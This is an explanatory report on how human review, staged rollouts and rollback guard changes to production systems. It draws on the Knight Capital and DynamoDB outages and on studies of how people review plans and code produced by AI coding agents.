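# Human review, staged rollout and rollback as safeguards for automated changes to production systems

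## How a change reaches production, and what happened at Knight Capital in 2012

Banks, airlines, shops and hospitals run on software that engineers change often, sometimes many times a day. Production means the live systems and data that users depend on, as opposed to the copies engineers keep for testing. A change is any alteration to production, such as new code, a different configuration (the system's settings), an edit to stored data, an extra server, or a reworded prompt that instructs an AI model. Most changes do no harm, but a few take a service down, so engineers use several safeguards. In human review, a person reads the change before it goes live. In a staged rollout, the change reaches a small part of the system before the rest. Rollback means returning a system to its last known good version.

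These safeguards developed when people wrote and installed changes themselves. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor or a command line, can now write a change, test it and start installing it. Which steps still need a person depends on what each step does, so it helps to follow one change from beginning to end.

### The path of one change

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers split an order between two addresses. The work starts with a design that sets out what the feature should do, which other systems it touches and how to undo it if it goes wrong. In *Moving Faster by Not Breaking Things*, Sheehy and Reed, two engineers at the web content delivery company Akamai, recommend that the team also write down numerical measures of success and failure at this stage. In one of their examples, a rise of 50 milliseconds in response time halts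 the rollout, and more than two gigabytes of extra memory use triggers a reversal. Agreeing on these limits beforehand means the team doesn't have to argue over a graph during an outage.

An engineer or an agent then writes the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the edits to the shared code. A colleague reads the edits and approves them or sends them back. Reviewers miss things, which is one reason for the later steps. Meanwhile, the pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys a change, runs the new code on known inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Review and testing are gates, points where a change stops until a person or an automated check lets it pass.

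No test copy behaves exactly like production, so some faults appear only after deployment, the step that installs the code on production machines. Akamai's software, for example, has to handle the traffic of the whole internet, and Sheehy and Reed point out that there is no second internet to test it on. A staged rollout limits the damage from such faults by releasing the change to growing fractions of machines, regions or users, with a check at each step. The first small group is called the canary, and the wait at each step is called the bake time. A fault that appears in the canary has a small blast radius, which is the engineers' term for how much of the system and how many users a failure can reach.

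*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, which owns Facebook, checks changes during a staged rollout. As a rollout moves from one phase to the next, the pipeline sends a request to a program named the Service Health Checker, which looks up measurements such as crashes, error rates and processor load on the machines that have the change. Where it can, it compares them with the same measurements on machines that do not, because traffic varies through the day and a jump in errors at noon may be happening on every machine. If the changed machines are doing worse, most of Meta's production pipelines automatically restore the old version. Every code and configuration change at Meta has to pass this check.

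Some faults take hours of traffic to show, so monitoring continues after the last step. If a fault appears, the team can roll back to the old version or roll forward, which means fixing the fault with a new change. Rollback is usually faster because nobody has to write a fix, but it works only if the old version still works with the rest of the system. If the shop has already sent ten thousand customers a wrong delivery notice, rolling back will not unsend it. After a serious incident, the team writes a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what repairs will follow.

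Few organisations put every change through all of this with equal care. Sheehy and Reed point out that a system whose failure would inconvenience dozens of people does not need the same precautions as one whose failure could halt financial or life-saving services. Many companies formalise this with risk tiers, which group changes or systems that require the same level of checking.

### Deploying and releasing, approving and supervising

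Deployment installs code on the machines, and release makes its features available to users. The two can happen days apart if engineers wrap the new code in a feature flag, a switch that turns deployed code on or off without a new deployment. The shop could install its split-delivery code on Monday with the flag off, turn the flag on for one customer in a hundred on Thursday, and turn it off again within seconds if orders go wrong.

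Code behind a flag sits on production machines, ready to run, so flipping the flag changes production as surely as installing new code does, though often with fewer checks. Teams sometimes use flags to avoid reviews. In the *Introduction* to Google's book on keeping services running, the founder of the Google group that does this work recalls that when an operations team imposes launch reviews, developers tend to hold fewer "launches" and more "flag flips".

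People can also be involved in a change in two ways. In the first, called human in the loop, an action waits for a person's approval. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch bank ING does this in five stages. A team registers the change, assesses its risk, obtains approval, carries it out within an agreed time window and then evaluates the result. At the third stage, the product owner, who is responsible for that piece of software, must accept the quality and risks of anything going to production. ING cancels changes that do not get approval.

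In Meta's rollouts, a person supervises changes instead of approving them. The software advances the change or reverses it and notifies the owner, who can investigate and intervene. Some of Meta's pipelines instead pause when a check fails and call an engineer. If the person does nothing, a supervised change goes ahead, whereas one that needs approval stays out of production. A supervisor therefore adds little safety without a clear, timely signal and a way to stop the system.

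Google's engineers prefer to automate the repetitive parts of a rollout because, they say, people grow tired, over-familiar and inattentive. Automation is also faster, which matters at Slack, the workplace messaging company, because it found that interruptions of up to about ten minutes bothered customers much less than longer ones. Slack's *Deploy Safety*, published in October 2025, describes the resulting targets of ten minutes to detect and repair a bad deployment automatically and twenty minutes when a person does it. The hours of customer impact from Slack's own changes fell by 90% between a peak in early 2024 and January 2025, with the sharpest improvement after Slack introduced automatic rollback. Slack was running many projects at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to rollback.

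### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey broker that, with its customers, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a faulty deployment cost it more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, investigated, and the facts here come from its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings but agreed to pay 12 million dollars. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their direct access to markets.

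The software at fault was an order router called SMARS. It received a customer's order, the "parent", and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to trading venues until it had filled the parent. The New York Stock Exchange was opening a programme for retail investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote code so its customers could take part.

The trouble began in the design, when Knight's engineers reused an old flag to mark orders for the new programme. The flag had formerly switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed from the servers. They planned to delete Power Peg in the same deployment that installed the new code, so that the flag would have only one meaning. This design was safe only if the deployment reached every server. Using a new flag would have removed that dependence.

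Power Peg was also broken. It had relied on a counter that added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the child orders when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on the servers held a latent defect, a fault that is present but harmless until particular conditions occur. Testing Power Peg or removing the dead code could have served as a safeguard. The SEC noted that Knight had no written protocol for unused code on its production servers, and judged that a required retest in 2005 could have exposed the fault.

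Knight deployed the new code in stages, on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to. The missing check was the easiest gap in the case to close, and the SEC judged that a "simple double-check" could have averted the event. Ordinary code review would probably not have helped at this point, because the new code was sound and ran correctly on the seven servers that had it.

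The staging did not help either. The exchange's programme had not yet opened, so the new code had little or no real work to do when a fault might have appeared on only one or two machines. Although Knight deployed the code gradually, it in effect released everything at once on the morning of 1 August. A staged rollout helps only if each step puts the change to use and a person or program examines the result.

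From about 8:01 that morning, pre-market orders triggered automatic emails that referred to SMARS and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Knight lacked monitoring that would have called someone's attention to the error. Google's engineers call any system "fundamentally flawed" if it depends on a person reading an email and deciding whether to act.

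When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. With no working counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

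Knight had no automatic way to stop the unwanted orders. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, though another part of Knight's system had correctly recorded the parent orders as filled. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff, who were supervisors in the sense of the previous section, did see the position growing. However, their monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. They also had no guidance on when to use their power to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

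The engineers then blamed the new code and rolled it back on the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so the seven began to behave like the eighth. The previous version had been safe in July only because no orders carried the flag then, so it was not safe to restore in August. Knight also had no incident response procedure that might have led someone to shut off the router before diagnosing the problem.

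Knight had suffered a smaller loss ten months earlier. After a disaster-recovery exercise in October 2011, one of its trading desks was still using test data when the market opened on the Monday, and the firm lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for only preventing a repeat of the same problem, without checking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

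### How many outages begin with a change

Knight's loss was extreme, but its origin in a change to a live system was ordinary. Google's engineers estimate that roughly 70% of outages come from such changes. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems from between 2010 and 2017, lists new versions of programs as the trigger for 37% of outages, configuration updates for 31% and hardware for 2%.

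More recent counts are similar. Slack traced 73% of its customer-facing incidents to its own changes. Komodor's *2025 Enterprise Kubernetes Report* (2025) puts the figure at 79% of production incidents, though Komodor sells tools for managing such systems and has an interest in a high number. Atlassian, the software company behind Jira, gives a lower figure of "up to 50-60%" in *Pull request intervention for infrastructure as code risks*. The differences between these figures mean little, because each company decides for itself what counts as an incident and when a change is to blame. The fact that they all find about half or more is better evidence. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) examined the failure reports of two large cloud providers, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, and found that configuration errors were the most common cause, and by a wide margin for outages that spread across several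 regions.

The pattern holds for software services but not for all computer outages. Power failure remains the leading cause of serious data-centre outages, according to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026).

A trigger is also different from a defect. At Knight, the deployment triggered a seven-year-old defect. Sometimes the trigger is not a change at all. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026, when an unusual load triggered a bug that had shipped in July and had no effect for over three months. A tally of only recent changes would miss the July deployment.

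Most outages start with a change, but most changes do not cause incidents. Kapel and colleagues studied 175,000 changes that ING made over one year and could link about 2.4% of them, some 4,000, to an incident in the bank's two most urgent classes. The true share may be higher, since they counted a change only if the incident's record named it. Even so, an approver at ING sees around forty harmless changes for each harmful one, which makes it hard to stay attentive. The 4,000 harmful changes had come through a process that requires a person's approval.

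### How many changes agents start

If changes trigger most outages, it matters who or what makes them, and how fast. Vercel, which hosts web applications, announced in a press release of 17 June 2026 that coding agents now triggered more than half of deployments to its infrastructure, up from less than 3% six months earlier. Its earlier post, *Agentic Infrastructure*, gave a share of over 30%, three quarters of it from Anthropic's Claude Code, and an update to that post puts the share at more than 50% by September 2026.

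Much of this never reaches the public. Vercel can build a preview for each saved set of edits, which is a temporary copy of the site at its own web address where developers look at the result. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, paddo (2026) points out that the company's count includes previews and that agents generate a lot of them. An agent that makes twenty attempts at a page may account for twenty deployments but at most one change to production. The release does not separate previews from production deployments. Vercel also sells hosting and tools for agents, and its customers build web applications, which may suit agents better than a bank's payment system does. The figure is good evidence that agents now start a great deal of deployment work, but it only weakly supports conclusions about their share of live changes.

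Pull requests provide a second measure, one step earlier in the path. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the use of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub as of 1 December 2026 and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8%. A month earlier, *State of the Coding Agent Market*, also from Amplifying, reported 21% of 1,805. Each sample covers only the latest requests at one moment, so the drop may not be a trend. The method misses agents' work that people submit under their own names, and it doesn't cover the private code on which most companies run.

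## Reviewing the design before code is written

Some risks come from the design, whether an engineer or an agent writes the code. The reused flag at Knight Capital was one. In an architecture review, people who know the surrounding systems look for such risks before anyone builds the software.

When an online shop wants to split orders between two addresses, reviewers first ask what the feature depends on. If checkout calls an outside service to verify the second address, the shop stops selling whenever that service is down, unless the design lets unverified orders through. Reviewers also ask how the feature can fail, for example whether a customer who clicks twice gets two parcels. They then consider the blast radius, which is how much damage a failure could do. A shop that keeps all its orders in one database can damage all of them with one bad update, even if it installs the code on one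 machine at a time. Finally, they ask whether the team can undo the change. If the new version deletes the old address column, the old version no longer works. paddo advises teams to add the new column before removing the old one, and to keep both working long enough to allow a return to the old version.

Later checks either come too late to correct design decisions or depend on them. A code reviewer sees the edited lines, which may be correct even if the design is wrong. A staged rollout limits damage only if the design allows parts of the system to fail separately.

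### Design documents and readiness reviews

Review usually starts with a design document, in which an engineer describes the proposed system, the alternatives and the reasons for the choice, and colleagues comment on it. An important service may also go through a readiness review. *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the review Google holds before its site reliability engineers, the specialists who keep services running, take over a service from its developers. One to three specialists compare the service's design, monitoring and recent incidents with a checklist. One item on the checklist is whether updates affect an unreasonably large share of the system at once. The specialists and developers then agree on improvements, make them together and train the team that will run the service.

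At first, Google reviewed services that were already live. Each review required two or three specialists and typically lasted two or three quarters, and by then the design was hard to change. Google therefore began to involve the specialists in designing important services. It also built shared frameworks of proven solutions so that each team doesn't have to build its own.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has development teams assess themselves with a checklist called the Operational Readiness Review. According to AWS's *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)*, the method's main value is that its questions come from an organisation's own incidents. After a failure, the team involved analyses the causes, and AWS turns the lessons into questions for other teams. Knight drew no such wider lessons from its 2011 loss. A list of past failures can miss new ones, so AWS's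 *The ORR tool* recommends including incidents that have not happened but worry the team. Because systems change after launch, the example customer in AWS's *OPS07-BP02 Ensure a consistent review of operational readiness* repeats part of the review every year.

The questions below draw on Google's review, Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist* from about 2005, and three questions that Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, wants answered for every change. The last two rows come from the DynamoDB outage described next. The answers need to be specific. For a purchase, "It will retry" is not enough, because a retry can duplicate the order.

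| Question | Answer the review should produce |
|---|---|
| What does the system need in order to work? | A list of dependencies, with those it can run without marked as optional |
| What happens when a dependency is slow, down or returns something unexpected? | A time limit, a limit on retries and a fallback for each |
| What happens when a machine or a data centre stops? | The name of the copy that takes over, and the expected delay |
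| How much of the system can one update reach at once? | A maximum share of users, and the boundary that enforces it |
| Which steps can nobody undo? | A list of them, with a tested correction for each |
| How will the team know that the change is wrong? | A measurement, and the value at which the rollout stops |
| What happens if two copies act at once, or one stalls halfway? | A condition that must always hold, and the step that enforces it |
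| Do the repair tools need the part that has broken? | A repair procedure that works without that part |

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, an AWS database service, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and the resulting failures lasted until the following afternoon. AWS explained the cause in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and AWS engineer Craig Howard added detail in a conference talk. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

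Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, so AWS updates their directory entries automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the Enactor, puts the latest plan into the directory. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that the work continues if one fails. Before updating a name in the directory, an Enactor must obtain a lock, which only one copy can hold at a time.

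Other AWS teams use DynamoDB to hold such locks. DynamoDB's engineers could not, because they might need the Enactor to repair DynamoDB, so they stored the locks in the directory. An architecture review should find this kind of dependency, as the engineers did here.

Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. When it has finished, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it has just applied. On 19 October, the sequence was as follows:

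1. One Enactor picked up a plan and confirmed that it was newer than the plan in force.
2. It then failed several times in a row to obtain a lock, and waited before each new attempt. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans, applied it quickly to every name and started its cleanup.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and applied its old plan, overwriting the newer one. Its check was long out of date, and it didn't check again.
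5. The second Enactor's cleanup found a very old plan and deleted it. That plan was now the live one, so the directory no longer held any addresses for DynamoDB's main name.

The next update should have repaired the record. However, each update also saved a pointer to the plan it replaced, so that operators could roll back. There was now no plan to point to, which the software could not handle, so every further update failed. Many of the operators' repair tools also relied on the Enactor working. The engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m.

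The designers had considered that an Enactor might apply a slightly outdated plan, and judged this harmless because a later update would correct it. A reviewer would have exposed the race by asking what happens if an Enactor stalls after its check and resumes much later. The plan it applies is then live and also old enough for the cleanup to delete. The system could prevent this by rechecking the plan's age in the same step that applies it. The cleanup could also confirm, in the same step as the deletion, that the plan is not live.

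Reviewers could easily have missed the problem. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the failure: the extra Enactors, the lock, the cleanup, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback feature. Engineers had added each one to make the system more reliable or easier to understand, and each would probably pass review on its own.

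### What a formal model could have found

Formal modelling lets a computer search for such combinations. An engineer describes the design mathematically, as a set of states and the steps between them, and lists invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. A program called a model checker then tries the steps in every possible order. If an invariant fails, the checker prints the sequence that led to the failure. Ordinary tests are poor at finding faults that depend on timing. Howard said that a test might run a million times without hitting the sequence that caused the outage.

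Ten days after the outage, Younas (2025) built a small model from AWS's public description of it, with one Planner and two Enactors, in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*. Younas tried two invariants, the simpler being that nothing may delete the live plan, and checking either one exposed the same fault. In the checker's example, the faster Enactor applied plan 4 and began its cleanup, the slower one applied plan 3, and the cleanup then deleted plan 3. Younas fixed the model by making the relevant steps indivisible, so that no other Enactor could act between them.

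A model reveals such a fault only if it contains enough detail. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a version written in TLA+, a modelling language that AWS also uses. The first draft treated all of an Enactor's work as one indivisible step, so the race could not occur. The race appeared once the modeller split that work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Both modellers also had the advantage of knowing what had gone wrong.

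AWS had no formal model of its DNS automation before the outage. When it built one afterwards, it found that the original design was correct. Small changes to the implementation had introduced the race later, so a model made at the design stage would not have found it. AWS keeps an up-to-date model of a different part of DynamoDB, the rules for copying data between machines. On a mailing list for TLA+ users, Markus quotes an Amazon paper that says engineers add each new feature affecting these rules to the model and check it again. The paper credits this with catching subtle bugs before the code went live.

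Keeping a model and the code in agreement used to be hard. After the outage, AWS's engineers used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare the new model with the code that had been running that night. It found the differences that had led to the race condition, but also others that were only simplifications in the model, so the engineers had to judge which ones mattered. If such comparisons become easy enough, teams could repeat them after every change.

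### Dividing a system into cells

Even reviewers who missed the race condition could have asked how many customers one bad DNS record would affect. AWS produced a single DNS plan for the whole region because that made capacity easier to manage, so a bad record would affect every customer who used DynamoDB's main address there.

The alternative is to divide a service into cells, separate copies that each serve some of the customers, so that a fault in one cell leaves the others running. By October 2025, AWS had been dividing DynamoDB into cells for years but had not yet done so for DNS management. Cells are much easier to include in a new design than to add to a large service that customers already use.

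A system divided into cells needs a way to send each customer to the right cell. Howard recommends that most teams put a simple router in front of the cells, although a failure of the router makes every cell unreachable. The DynamoDB team is instead giving each cell its own DNS name and DNS automation. The cells then share less, but customers have to update their software. Dividing a system also makes capacity harder to plan, and it can lead to fewer large outages but more small ones because of the added complexity.

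### Approving a plan before an agent writes the code

When agents write the code, some teams do much of their review before coding starts. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the existing code, proposes changes and waits for approval before editing anything. In specification-driven development, people and agents first write a fuller description of what the software should do. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewing this specification should replace code review as the main quality gate, since an agent can regenerate the code whenever the specification changes. This works only if people find the errors in the specification and agents follow it.

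People often read plans quickly. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could reverse the result. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Some errors also cannot be seen from the plan alone. One agent proposed a dependency that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. A reviewer who knows about such restrictions can catch errors that the agent has no way to detect.

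Felder and colleagues then asked 16 developers, some of them students and researchers, to plan two features each for a bookmark manager. The developers planned one feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other in Waypoint, the researchers' own tool, which lists a plan's assumptions and decisions and lets the reviewer comment on each. With Waypoint, participants corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7 in the ordinary mode, and asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6. Review and revision took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 minutes in the ordinary mode.

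So people improve plans, and the way a tool presents plans seems to matter. However, the researchers did not plant known errors, so their study can't show what share of errors reviewers catch. In 7 of the 32 sessions, the participant made no comment or correction. Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, although their scores on a short comprehension quiz were not significantly better.

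The researchers next had agents implement all 32 approved plans without supervision, and checked whether they carried out 51 requests that participants had added to the plans. With Waypoint, the agents carried out 31 of 33 requests. In the ordinary mode they carried out 11 of 18, and most of the omissions were planned tests or final checks. The size of the gap is uncertain because the numbers are small and the requests differed between the two tools. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests, as did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. However, one of the 32 left out the planned web and mobile changes, which the tests did not cover, so a person who relied on the approved plan and the test results would have thought it was complete.

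In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents built on four models tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan was to find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, repair the code and check the repair, but nothing forced the agents to follow it. The researchers scored each run on whether the agent covered the steps, kept them in order and avoided adding others. For example, an agent that read the code, edited it and submitted the result had covered only half the plan. Agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with none, and reminders every five steps helped further, but a poor plan was worse than no plan. The models were older than those in the Waypoint study, and the plan was a general working procedure, not the design of a feature. Still, the newer agents in that study also skipped steps that a person had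 approved.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that some of the 17 experienced developers they studied, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent did. Checking the plan took less effort than reading the code, but a developer who reads only the plan cannot see where the agent departed from it.

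In other projects, people have little chance to review the design. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects and found that in six of them, agents had committed every specification to the project's records. One prompt was just "you can write the spec". Across the projects, 14% of specifications were committed in the same set of edits as the code they described, so the records show no point when a person could have approved the design before the code was written.

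Specifications also go out of date, much as AWS's DNS automation drifted from its design. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and studied 266 public code repositories. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably with specifications, but that planning and review took more effort. They said they compared the code with the specification mainly when they finished a change, and seldom afterwards. Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, proposes a gate that blocks a change from being merged if the code and specification no longer match. This could catch an agent that departs from the specification, but not an error that was already in the specification when a person approved it.

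## What people catch and miss when they review code

An approved design can still lead to faulty code, so most teams review the code as well. Reviewers find some faults, though fewer serious ones than developers and managers expect. Review also keeps code readable and spreads knowledge of it. But review takes time, and agents now write code faster than many teams can read it.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

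Formal code review comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described inspections, meetings at which about four people went through a program to find its errors: the program's designer, the programmer who coded it, a tester and a trained moderator, preferably from another project. Fagan had started out in hardware engineering, and later recalled that an error cast in silicon meant fixing the design, scrapping the parts and making new ones, so hardware engineers tried hard to find errors before production.

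Before the meeting, each participant studied the program alone, at about 125 lines an hour. In the meeting, one of them talked the group through every piece of logic and every branch, at about 150 lines an hour, while the others looked for errors using checklists. They noted each error and moved on without discussing how to fix it. Sessions lasted two hours at most, because people found fewer errors after that. The programmer then fixed the errors and the moderator checked the fixes. At these rates, four people needed a combined total of nearly 60 hours to prepare and inspect a thousand lines.

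In part of an operating system, inspections raised coding productivity by 23%, even counting the time they took, because errors took less work to fix early. In later tests, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in walk-throughs, which are looser group meetings without fixed roles. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another eight per thousand, and none appeared in the first six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. These figures suggest that people can find most errors if they read slowly and look for nothing else. However, the figures come from Fagan, who invented the method, and cover only a handful of programs. He warned that IBM's results might not hold everywhere.

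Few teams had time to work this way. Besides doing the reading, they had to schedule a meeting everyone could attend. Open-source projects, whose contributors rarely share an office, instead sent proposed edits to mailing lists, where others commented when they could. Companies later built tools that show the old and new code side by side and let reviewers attach comments to particular lines. GitHub's pull request is now the best-known example.

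*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) measured how light code review had become at Google, using logs of about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and was reviewed in under four hours. For more than 80% of changes, the author answered at most one round of comments. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

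### What reviewers find

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. They observed and interviewed 17 code reviewers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In each survey group, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for review, but only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects. Of those 78, 65 dealt with small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, six with high-level problems, and five with security. Another 29% of the comments suggested improvements, such as making code clearer or removing unused lines.

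The main obstacle was understanding the change. To tell whether code is wrong, a reviewer has to know what it is for and what the surrounding code requires of it, whereas almost anyone can spot a badly named variable. Some interviewees admitted that when they didn't know the code, they looked only for obvious bugs. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same change.

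*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) later reported similar proportions at Microsoft. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability, which is how easily people can understand and change the code later. The paper's title goes further than this evidence. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the share of comments about defects differs from the share of defects that reviewers find. If 15 out of 100 comments identify real defects, the reviewers caught three-quarters of the defects if the code had 20, but only a tenth if it had 150.

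Fagan estimated the share of defects found, but for a much slower kind of review. Neither Microsoft study did so for the lighter kind. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 developers about a change that a colleague had recently reviewed, and only two said the comments had found a bug. Many of the changes may have been too small to contain one, so it is still unclear what fraction of defects everyday review catches. There is better evidence that reviewers mostly comment on other matters and that the defects they do raise are usually small. A team should not count on review to expose a defect like the race condition in DynamoDB's automation.

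### What else a second reader adds

All 44 developers in the Google survey still called code review valuable. According to one of the company's first employees, Google introduced it mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Clear code also helps with safety, since an engineer repairing the shop's split-delivery feature during an outage will be quicker if the code is easy to understand.

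Review also spreads knowledge, so more than one person can repair a given piece of code. Google's developers had seen far more files than they had edited, because they also reviewed other people's changes. Newer developers received more than twice as many comments per change as experienced ones, which suggests review was teaching them. At Microsoft, one manager used review to prepare "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood.

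The reviewer is also a second person who answers for the change. Knight Capital had no such person when its technician missed a server. Managers told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to alter the code in secret. Accountability can also make people more careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

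### How to carry out a useful review

Much of the work falls to the author, before the reviewer has read a line.

1. The author keeps the change small. At Microsoft, comments became noticeably less useful once a review covered 20 or more files, and about 90% of Google's changes touch fewer than ten. An author can often split a large change, for example by adding the new address column in one pull request and the code that uses it in the next.
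2. The author explains what the change does and why. If an agent wrote the code, reviewers want to know that a person stands behind it. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about 60% of respondents asked for things like a human rationale, disclosure of AI use or a clear human owner before they would start a review.
3. Someone who knows the code reviews it. Czerwonka and colleagues found that authors considered only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code. By the reviewer's third time there, the figure was about 67%. Google's review tool therefore suggests people who have recently edited or reviewed the same files.
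4. The reviewer sets aside time to read and, following Fagan, stops after two hours.
5. The reviewer first checks that the change solves the stated problem, and then looks for ways to break it. What happens if a customer submits the form twice, or if the program stops halfway? A checklist of the team's past errors helps here. Automated tools can deal with the formatting.
6. If the purpose is still unclear, the reviewer talks to the author. Microsoft's reviewers did this in person in 20% to 40% of cases.
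7. The reviewer reads the repairs too, because a fix can introduce a new error. Fagan had the whole team inspect the material again if more than 5% of it had changed.

### How much code a team can read

A team can estimate how much code it has time to review. If eight engineers each have five hours a week for review, they have 40 hours in total. At 300 lines an hour, twice the pace of Fagan's meetings, they can read 12,000 lines a week. If the team produces 8,000 lines a week, reading them takes about 27 hours and leaves about 13 for questions.

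If agents raise the output to 24,000 lines a week, reading all of it at the same pace takes 80 hours, or ten hours per engineer. If the engineers have only the original 40 hours, they must read 600 lines an hour or let 12,000 unread lines pile up every week. After four weeks, the queue would hold 48,000 lines, which is four weeks of reading. This calculation assumes that each line has one reader and that all lines are equally hard to review. In practice, a reviewer can skim a list of translated button labels but not the code that charges a customer's card.

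In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with agents in August and September 2026. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. About half also had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions as careless, duplicated or otherwise unusable. The 69% is therefore a rough guide to opinion among agent users, and it doesn't measure how much code goes unread.

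One response is to use some of the time that agents save on writing code to review it. This may already be happening. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The median respondent reported six to ten hours of review a week, well above the 3.2 hours Google measured a decade earlier, although self-reported hours are less reliable than logs.

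Reviewers have also responded by changing what they look for. In the same survey, 71% of those asked said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was because AI tools now clear up many small faults and because there is too much code to read closely. More than half said they put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. Respondents also tended to say that authors discussed designs with them less beforehand, so some reviewers now first see a design when the code is finished and hard to rework.

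AI reviewers alone did not solve the problem, since developers who used them reported no less difficulty keeping up with reviews. The developers found it more helpful when their organisation made time for review, or when authors and tools did more checking before a colleague saw the change.

### Why more code can mean shallower review

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanisms behind these complaints in what practitioners write. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label a sample of 3,100, and built a causal model from the labels, largely by hand. In this model, reviewers with too much to read start to skim, and eventually they also lose the motivation to review well.

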